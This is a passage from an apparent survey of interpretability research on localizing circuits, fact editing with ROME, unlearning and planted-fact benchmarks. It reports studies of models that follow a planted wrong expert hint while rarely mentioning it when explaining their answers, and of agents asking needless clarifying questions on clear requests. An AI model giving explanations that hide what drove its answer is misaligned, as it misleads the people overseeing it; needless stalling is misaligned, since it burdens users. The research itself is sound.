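If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowered it by 58 points on average, the gap would be 2 points.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
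|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were stable from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components, so they would count as successful localizations by the usual standards. But under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, which a comparison with random components cannot show.

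Neuron circuits were far more specific than whole-component circuits, but most of the neurons that mattered for one prompt did not recur in half of the others. The 3.9% that did recur amount to roughly a thousand neurons per list. This is well above chance, since almost none would appear in half of 1,000 lists if the method picked neurons at random. Relative to the random controls, removing the recurring neurons generally did more damage than removing the whole-component circuits. The exception was the task with two names, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

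The gap can be small even when some members of a circuit are specific to its task. Suppose the four-unit network had another unit, g, that responds to the Colosseum, and that the answer "Rome" also depends on h3. The Eiffel Tower circuit would be h1 and h3, and the Colosseum circuit would be g and h3. Removing either circuit would remove h3 and so destroy both answers. The gap would therefore be zero, even though h1 and g are each specific to one task.

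Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their task by splitting each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in every prompt's list. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing an exclusive part usually harmed other tasks as much as its own. Only addition had a clearly specific part. When it was removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% of theirs.

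MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared the same 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of each EAP-IG circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23, but only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. If the task circuits are about that size, any two must share most of their components, whatever the tasks are. The high overlap in Gemma 2 2B therefore partly reflects how few of these large units were available to select.

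Changing the scoring method also changed the circuit, and by more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Another method might therefore find only part of a given list of "addition components".

Overlap between circuits may not mean that a model solves two tasks with the same algorithm. Earlier researchers found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. They also suggest a more favourable reading, that models learn general operations and reuse them, which would make the shared components worth studying for their own sake.

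Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often hope will be cleaner units than neurons, did not resolve the trade-off. In Gemma-2-2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

### A sparse set without evidence of the content

Ablating another task's circuit is one way to tell whether a circuit is specific to its task or important in general. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that every positive result needs this kind of control, which repeats the procedure without the information the claim is about.

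Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The question is whether the computation behind their explanation still uses the expert's choice.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 highest-scoring components accounted for 2.42 times as much of the recommendation's effect on the explanation as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. This seemed to suggest that the effect was concentrated in those components. But on a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its spread, both below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set before running the test.

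Eftekharizadeh sums this up as "Concentration is not access". The failed check alone shows only that the measurement was too unreliable to support the claim, not that the 24 components are generic. Two further experiments test the content more directly.

The first copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the model's predictions by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the recommendation itself. Copying from a run in which the expert had recommended a different option moved them almost as much, by 0.189. The original effect came largely from misaligned token positions, and after correcting the alignment, Eftekharizadeh found no reliable difference between the two sources.

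The second looked for a direction in the residual stream that encodes which option the expert named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions it found accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation. Erasing them shifted the explanation by 0.28% of the recommendation's natural effect, more than erasing random directions with similar geometry did. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that shift, so the claim failed this control even though it would have passed the random one.

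A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the scrambled-label test for one type of intervention, but the edits along the real direction were about 3 times as large as those along the scrambled directions and 12 times as large as those along the random ones, so size could explain the result. A failed control leaves the claim unestablished, but Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that explanations do not depend on the recommendation, because the information could travel by a route the experiment did not test.

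### Stating what a circuit claim assumes

Lin and Liu, who found no dedicated section on causal assumptions in the papers they audited, propose to make such sections standard. Their model is econometrics, where authors routinely say what must be true for their data to support a causal conclusion. They would require a paper to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association.
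2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if key assumptions were wrong.

For the indirect-object circuit, they list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the margin captures the behaviour. The original paper had already tested something close to the first assumption, and reported sets of heads for which completeness failed badly. The proposal might have changed how the original paper and later readers described the circuit more than it would have changed the experiments.

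Lin and Liu answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by limiting the rule to papers that use causal language. They answer the worry that formal requirements are premature by letting authors use any causal framework they like. The objection that such sections would become boilerplate is harder to dismiss, because Lin and Liu rely on reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, and their own two coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

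Their list also omits uniqueness and specificity to a task. Méloux and colleagues point out that circuit papers use phrases such as "discover the circuit", which assume uniqueness without stating it. Researchers can test uniqueness by repeating the search under other reasonable settings, and specificity by ablating the circuits of unrelated tasks.

### One mechanism at too fine a grain

One defence of circuits is that, although searches return different sets, the differences don't matter because a more general description can cover them. In the four-unit network, one search might return h1 and h3 and another h2 and h3. Each is part of a single description, "h3 together with at least one of h1 and h2".

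*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a similar explanation for its results. When several connections can do the same work, a method that removes them one at a time has to keep one, and small differences between prompts determine which. A separate measure of importance supports this. Connections unique to one frequency band mostly ranked near or below the cut-off on that measure, while those common to all bands ranked well above it.

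The defence fits the Pythia circuits well, but a coarser description has drawbacks. Testing whole components instead of single connections inflates the score, and in this study it raised the accuracy of the part common to all bands by 22 to 85 percentage points. A coarse description can also be stable across repeated searches without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani's whole components were stable across prompts, but they hardly distinguished addition from science questions.

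The alternative circuits may exist because the search is unstable, because several small circuits describe the same computation, or because the model contains independent pathways that each produce the behaviour. The Pythia study directly supports the first two explanations but leaves the third open, since testing it would require ablating several of the circuits separately and together. Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that can each flip the same answer, so the third explanation is worth testing. If the pathways are independent, removing one leaves the behaviour in place, and calling them one mechanism would hide that.

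Méloux and colleagues consider the more pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it. This standard is reasonable for prediction and control, but meeting it doesn't show that the behaviour is located in one particular set of components, because a different set could meet it too.

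## Editing and unlearning: whether located components are the best ones to change

Much of the interest in localization comes from the idea that researchers who know which weights hold a fact should be able to correct or delete it there and leave the rest of the model alone. Many papers also treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited weights hold the fact. Both arguments assume that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it. Experiments on fact editing mostly contradict this assumption, but some experiments on unlearning, which means making a model lose information it has learned, support it.

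### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons form a key k, and the block's output, Wk, is the value returned for that key. To store a new fact, ROME changes W so that one key returns a new value while other keys return nearly what they did before.

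Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. The editor records the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. Their average is the key k\*.
2. Gradient descent searches for a block output v\* that makes the later layers predict "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
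3. A formula then changes the weights so that k\* returns v\*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how active the neurons are, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Dividing by it moves the change towards neurons that other text rarely uses. For example, suppose a block has two neurons and one output, the key is (1, 1), and the output has to rise by 5. If other text used both neurons equally, each weight would rise by 2.5. If C has 4 for the first neuron, 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), Λ is 5/1.25 = 4, and the weights rise by 1 and 4. The output for the key still rises by 5, but the output for a text that activates only the first neuron, to a value of 1, now rises by 1 instead of 2.5.

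On 10,000 question-answering facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME and 99.6% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a harder dataset of false statements. They report that ROME's edits there carried over to new wordings without affecting other subjects, while competing methods achieved only one or the other. They took this as confirmation that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts.

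However, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence about that layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. The second step of ROME also searches for any output that leads the later layers to produce "Paris", and such an output may exist in places that played no part in producing the original answer.

In the four-unit network, h4 is a unit like this. It responds to the Eiffel Tower but has no effect on the margin, which is m = h3 × min(1, h1 + h2) − 0.5. Suppose an editor gives h4 an outgoing weight of −1, which subtracts h4 from the margin. The margin for the Eiffel Tower falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the network outputs "Rome", and the margin for the Colosseum stays at −0.5. The edit is perfectly specific, although causal tracing, ablation and gradient attribution all gave h4 a score of zero before the edit. It also leaves the original computation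 intact, so resetting the weight brings "Paris" back.

### Tracing effects against editing success

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Two averages can peak at similar layers even if the trace of an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly.

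For each fact they computed the fractional tracing effect at each layer, restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers and keeping the largest effect over all tokens. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6, the method's default in GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last of the model's 28. Their main measure of success was

rewrite score = [P_after(new answer) − P_before(new answer)] / [1 − P_before(new answer)]

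An edit that raises the new answer from a probability of 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Hase and colleagues measured the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which would be positive if editing worked best where tracing locates the fact. It was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. They also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

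One reason for caution is that ROME's edits almost always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The score on reworded prompts is a better test because most of its variation was between facts edited at the same layer. Layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variance in that score, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

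Another possibility is that every layer stores part of each fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. They also replaced causal tracing with ablation, setting MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. Ablation did not predict editing success either. The result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset.

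Layer choice still matters, since it was by far the best predictor. The default of layer 6 came from averaged tracing results. Averages may therefore help identify a reasonable range of layers, but the trace of a particular fact gives no reason to edit that fact at a different layer.

### Making the editing problem resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. Their example is a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model correctly places in Spain. They edited the model with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over five layers), and by fine-tuning either one layer or five. The last column gives the largest amount that tracing added to the explained variance with any of these methods.

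| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal | Largest addition from tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Normal | Raise "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise "Spain" | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Subject hidden by noise | Raise "Spain" | 3.2 |

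Only Fact Forcing, with fine-tuning, gave a clear positive relationship. Comparing the problems suggests that the noise in its input is the reason, since neither changing the target answer nor lowering an answer's probability instead of raising it made much difference. Tracing and Fact Forcing both depend on which layers can recover the right answer from a noisy input, whereas the other problems start from an intact one.

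Even for Fact Forcing, layer choice explained far more than the tracing effect did. An editor would still do better by always choosing an early-to-middle layer than by following each fact's trace. The result is especially strange for Fact Erasure, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

### What the result leaves standing

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates over five or ten other layers. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The edit to h4 likewise outweighs the original answer instead of replacing it.

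They do not test this explanation, and they point out a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where information enters the stream. The earlier evidence is unclear. Meng and colleagues cite a study of BERT as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

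The tracing results are still partly useful. They drew attention to the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there than at another token. Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact analysis would be stronger evidence than this average comparison. They conclude that tracing shows where a forward pass carries information about a fact, but not where to intervene to change it.

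If so, a successful edit cannot confirm a localization, because it doesn't show that editing works better where the localization score is higher, or that the same change would fail elsewhere. Wang and Veitch reached a similar conclusion by editing randomly chosen attention heads. Neither result shows that the original localization was wrong.

### Removing information so that it stays removed

Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit took effect, which is an easy standard to meet. An edit like the one to h4 would meet it even though the old information would remain in the model, where a different kind of question might still elicit it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of components affects how thoroughly a fact is removed.

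Guo and colleagues use the term *output tracing* for methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing and attribution patching. Their alternative is based on an account of recall much like the one Meng and colleagues proposed, in which earlier MLP blocks look up the subject's attributes and later components extract the one needed to answer the prompt. On this account, training the extraction components would only block one way of reading the fact, so Guo and colleagues trained the lookup blocks.

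To find these blocks, they used the sports of 1,567 athletes. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they used path patching for that dataset. They identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for MLP blocks that affect the answer through those components.

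Next they fine-tuned only the selected components, with extra training terms to protect other facts and general language ability. In one task the model had to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Components trained | Forgotten athletes, trained format (lower is better) | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice (lower is better) | Other athletes (higher is better) | General knowledge, MMLU (higher is better) |
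|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

The danger is clearest when the trained components come from attribution patching. The model never gave the forgotten sport in the trained format, yet it picked the right sport on 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup blocks prevented this, but training the whole model did nearly as well. These results are stronger evidence against output tracing than for localizing at all. All the forgotten athletes also share the same answer, so a model could score well below 25% by avoiding "basketball".

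Another task avoids the shortcut by assigning wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports in the data. Here only the edits to the lookup blocks carried over well to multiple choice. Models with these edits chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations.

Guo and colleagues then tried to recover the old answers by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information returned after edits to the lookup blocks, compared with up to 63% after edits based on causal tracing. But editing random components or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup blocks on this test. The same test was not very informative on CounterFact, because no more than 7% of the information returned after any method's edits.

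Probes of the models' activations gave similar results. After edits based on output tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Some of this is unavoidable, because an edit that changes only later layers leaves earlier activations unchanged. But that is also the best argument for editing the lookup stage, because doing so changes the information before later components can use it.

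The explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by attribution patching included 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLP blocks but only 9.1% of those in the lookup blocks. Those chosen by causal tracing included 30% of the extraction parameters and 36.4% of the lookup parameters, so causal tracing did not miss the lookup stage. Editing the lookup blocks may have worked better partly because training could change all of their parameters.

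### Strong traces that make poor targets

A study of models that process both images and text is more favourable to causal tracing. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove personal facts about particular people from models without using training examples about anyone else. They first fine-tuned the models on invented profiles containing such facts, then looked for the best layers to change.

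The corrupted runs in the traces replaced a person's photograph or name with someone else's. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MLP blocks had their largest effects at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 when the photograph was replaced, and at the name in layers 0 to 5 when the name was replaced. Attention had a strong peak at the last token in the middle-to-late layers.

Because a layer may only pass on information stored in earlier layers, Ko and colleagues also tested the weights. They copied weights from the model that had learned the profiles into the version from before that training. Copying only the MLP weights restored 79% of the improvement gained by copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. The figures add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap, but they suggest that the MLP blocks hold more of what the model learned.

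They then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to forget, using the same loss each time. Each set of MLP blocks covered the same number of layers.

| Part trained | Correct answers about people to forget (%) | Correct answers about other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP blocks with the largest tracing effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLP blocks with middling tracing effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
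| MLP blocks with the smallest tracing effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLP blocks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention around its tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Among the localized options, only training the MLP blocks with the largest tracing effects combined substantial forgetting with good retention, and it did better on both than training the whole language model. Training attention where its tracing effect peaked removed little. A large tracing effect was therefore not enough to identify a good target, and combining tracing with the weight test worked better.

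The collapse after training random blocks or those with the smallest effects is harder to interpret. The model lost its answers about everyone, which shows that this amount of training was too much for those blocks. Gentler training there might have made the model forget more selectively, so a fairer comparison would adjust the training for each set of blocks until the model forgot the same amount in each case.

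Ko and colleagues' finding does not conflict with Hase and colleagues' main result. Ko and colleagues used average tracing effects to choose one set of layers, then trained those layers on many facts. They did not test whether the trace for one person shows where to remove the facts about that person.

### Circuits that move during training

Training may change which components of a model matter. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task while trying to preserve performance on another, and followed circuits in both models. At each step they measured how much the causal effects of the connections had changed since the start.

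The circuits moved throughout training, even for tasks the model already answered perfectly. Attention components generally changed more than MLP components. A circuit found before training may therefore leave out components the model would later use, and freezing everything outside that circuit prevents the model from using them.

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic in three ways, updating all the components, 800 from the original circuit, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP components. Training only the circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training the random set. The benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights, whichever they are.

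Many unlearning papers report larger benefits from localization. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes this to those papers' focus on factual knowledge, which depends heavily on the more stable MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model forget either biology questions or how to continue a repeated sequence. In the table, forgetting is 100 minus the accuracy on the task to be forgotten.

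| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting (%) | Accuracy on the task to preserve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology questions | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Biology questions | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated sequences | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Repeated sequences | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Repeated sequences | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

The circuit's advantage over random components was larger for the biology questions, as the explanation predicts, but it was only 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in preservation. With one task of each kind, this is modest support for a general difference between knowledge and skills.

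Circuits can still be useful for choosing what to train. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found the circuit after full training, then used it to choose which components to train from the original weights. On arithmetic, this improved performance on both the target task and the preserved one. The method is impractical because it requires finishing the training before choosing what to train, but the result supports their claim that the original circuit was out of date.

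Some of the same researchers were more optimistic in an earlier paper, *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *CLUE* finds one circuit for the information to remove and another for the abilities to keep. It then uses a logic solver to separate the neurons that only one circuit needs from those that both need, and trains the two groups differently. The researchers report better forgetting and retention than with other localization methods. Sorting neurons this way addresses overlap between tasks, but the circuits still come from the model as it was before unlearning.

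### The same edit in five model families

A poor result in the unlearning experiments could mean that the localization was wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a case where an intervention on activations worked in every model tested, but a trained edit in the same region usually did not.

Zavattari and colleagues studied AI agents' tendency to ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user tells an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers screened 13 model families and studied the five that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on such requests.

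In each family they found a direction in the residual stream that separates the two responses at the last token of the prompt. Moving the activation along it, well past the typical value for an agent that acts, turned 72 to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions. Random directions changed at most one response, but they were tested only at the typical value. The fairer comparison is at the typical value, where the real direction changed 75% of responses in Phi-4 and only 12 to 20% in the other families, still clearly more than the random directions.

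They then tried to make the change permanent by training a small set of added weights. They trained two versions on the same data, one that could change only the layers around the located site and one that could change all layers. To pass, an edited model had to halve both the number of corrections it needed and a simulated supervisor's total workload. It also had to lose no more than 10 of roughly 100 legitimate questions and no more than five points on a test of general ability.

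| Model | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The localized edit was reliably better only in the Qwen family. When training could change any layer, it removed too many of Qwen's legitimate questions. In Gemma, the localized edit produced a model that never asked questions, even when the request was ambiguous.

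Varying how many of gemma's 26 layers received added weights suggests a reason. With three layers, the added weights could not learn the correction. With 8 to 12, the model stopped asking for clarification altogether. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when 18 layers had added weights. A site can therefore be effective for switching a behaviour off but too small for the model to learn when to leave it on.

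Zavattari and colleagues also tried to predict which models would suit a localized edit, and recorded their predictions in advance. Their first rule favoured models where the direction for asking was nearly independent of a direction for general question style. OLMo-3 met that condition, but the edit failed. Their second rule favoured models whose site was late in the network. The two rules disagreed about Phi-4, and both were wrong about its first run. The researchers had decided beforehand to limit such attempts, and proposed no third rule.

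The localized edit in Qwen trained 3.3 million parameters and the full edit trained 15 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of size. A control like the one in *Navigating by Old Maps*, which would train a set of layers elsewhere that is as large as the localized set, would show whether position mattered.

### When a working intervention point is enough

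Someone who only wants to change an answer can reasonably ignore where the model computes it, because ROME works across most of GPT-J and they can test the result directly. The same is true of interventions made while a model is running. Zavattari and colleagues applied their direction in Qwen only when one probe classified the request as clear and another predicted a question, and this removed 74 to 83% of failures. In gemma, the direction for question style reduced the supervisor's workload by 89%, while the direction they had found for asking itself, which was more closely tied to the behaviour, reduced it by 63%.

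The best place to edit can also depend on what the editor wants to protect. When Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general descriptions of the subject, later layers tended to do better, contrary to the trend for their other scores, so no single localization score could identify the best layer for both purposes.

This approach gives no assurance about prompts or training that the editor did not test. For a corrected date or a changed address, trying some reworded questions and related subjects may be enough. Removing private or dangerous information is more demanding, because someone may try to recover it by asking in another format, searching the activations or retraining the model. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, editing components that were adequate for suppressing an answer in one format left it available in another.

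In the four-unit network, an edit to h4 hides "Paris" only until someone resets the weight, and disabling h3, the general "name a place" switch, would destroy other answers too. A lasting edit that removes only this fact has to change both h1 and h2, so the editor must know every component that carries the fact. Identifying all of them is a stronger result than finding one component where an edit works.

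## Facts planted in known weights: testing localization against the truth

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which weights store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Training adjusts almost every weight on almost every batch of text and leaves no record of where each fact is stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that grading localization methods against another method's output is circular, because a high grade would show only that two methods agree.

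Alternatively, the experimenter can choose a set of weights, freeze the others, and train the model on a fact that was not in its earlier training data. Whatever the model learns must then be in the chosen weights.

The four-unit network can show this if its connections have adjustable weights:

m = h3 × min(1, w1·h1 + w2·h2) + w4·h4 − 0.5

Suppose w1, w2 and w4 all start at 0. The margin is then −0.5 on every prompt, so the network doesn't contain the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Training only w1, from 0 to 1, raises the margin to 0.5 for the Eiffel Tower and leaves it at −0.5 for the Colosseum. Setting w1 back to 0 removes the fact. The change in w1 is therefore necessary and sufficient for the fact, as long as the rest of the network stays the same.

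This establishes only where the model's weights changed when it learned the fact. Recalling the fact still requires h3, but identifying h3 would count as an error. If the experimenter trains thousands of weights instead of one, some of them may also contribute nothing.

### Finding planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, in models trained on older text. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random. They trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. Each localization method then named a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and Chang and colleagues measured

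recall = planted neurons that the method named / all planted neurons

They compared five methods. One ranks neurons by the size of their activations, multiplied by the length of their outgoing weight vectors. Another uses integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and a third zeroes each neuron separately and records how much the model's loss on the sentence rises. The other two learn a mask, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the mask to minimize

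loss on the sentence + λ × sum of the mask values

The second term, weighted by λ, pushes the mask to keep only the neurons needed for the sentence. One version of the mask allows intermediate values. The other uses a different penalty that drives the values close to 0 or 1, so each neuron is either on or off. The table gives recall in percent for Pythia-2.8B.

| Method | 1% planted, 1% named | 1% planted, 5% named | 0.1% planted, 0.1% named | 0.1% planted, 0.5% named |
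|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-or-off mask | 34.3 | 72.1 | 48.5 | 86.7 |
| Graded mask | 37.0 | 61.5 | 48.3 | 73.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 30.2 |
| Removing neurons one by one | 10.6 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 26.6 |
| Activation size | 7.8 | 30.5 | 21.6 | 52.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best. Chang and colleagues think the masks did best because each is trained on many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron individually. Removing neurons one by one misses redundant neurons such as h1 and h2. It was also by far the slowest method, taking about 8.5 hours for one text in Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a minute for the on-or-off mask.

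Even the masks missed at least half of the planted neurons when limited to selecting as many neurons as had been planted. Some of these misses may not be errors, since some planted neurons may contribute nothing to producing the sentence. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in a tenth as many neurons, recall rose for every method, even though recall from random guessing fell to a tenth of what it had been. With fewer neurons available, the model probably has to use a larger share of them.

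They also tested the methods on passages that models had memorized during ordinary training, including 505 for each of two Pythia models. The true location of these passages is unknown, so they zeroed the neurons each method picked and checked how well the model could still reproduce the passage. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the on-or-off mask lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on the other memorized passages. With integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 points on the target and 4.9 on the others. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

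In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. The masks may be too imprecise to separate related texts, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. Chang and colleagues leave this open. If the neurons are shared, no method could find a set that holds everything about one passage and nothing about the others.

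### Unlearning in the right weights and in the wrong ones

Good localization can help unlearning only if training the right weights works better than training others. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this without relying on any localization method by planting the information themselves. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

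1. They trained all the weights on 90% of the questions. The resulting model is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it has never seen the other 10%.
2. They picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on the remaining questions.
3. They made the model unlearn those questions, changing only the planted region. Then they started again from the same model and changed only a random region of equal size that contained none of the planted neurons.

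Lee and colleagues measured what a model remembers by how much of an answer it can complete unaided. If it needs the first three of ten tokens to supply the rest, its *extraction strength* is 0.7. Stronger unlearning usually lowers this score on the questions to keep as well as on those to forget, so a comparison at one arbitrary stopping point could favour either region. They therefore blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better balance.

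| Unlearning objective | Llama, random region | Llama, planted region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, planted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA (makes the answers less probable) | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO (treats the answers as bad examples) | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know") | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU (disrupts the internal activations) | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

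The planted region was ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in the other four, never by more than 0.007. Every p-value was above 0.3, both here and on a second measure that compares forgetting at a fixed level of general performance. Five random seeds cannot prove that the regions are equally good, but any advantage in this balance would have to be small. A smaller test on synthetic personal records gave 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

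One possible explanation is that these objectives constrain training too little, since most depend only on the model's final output, which many different changes could produce. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective in Llama, training each layer's MLP output to match that of the ideal model. Training the random region could match those outputs about as well as training the planted one.

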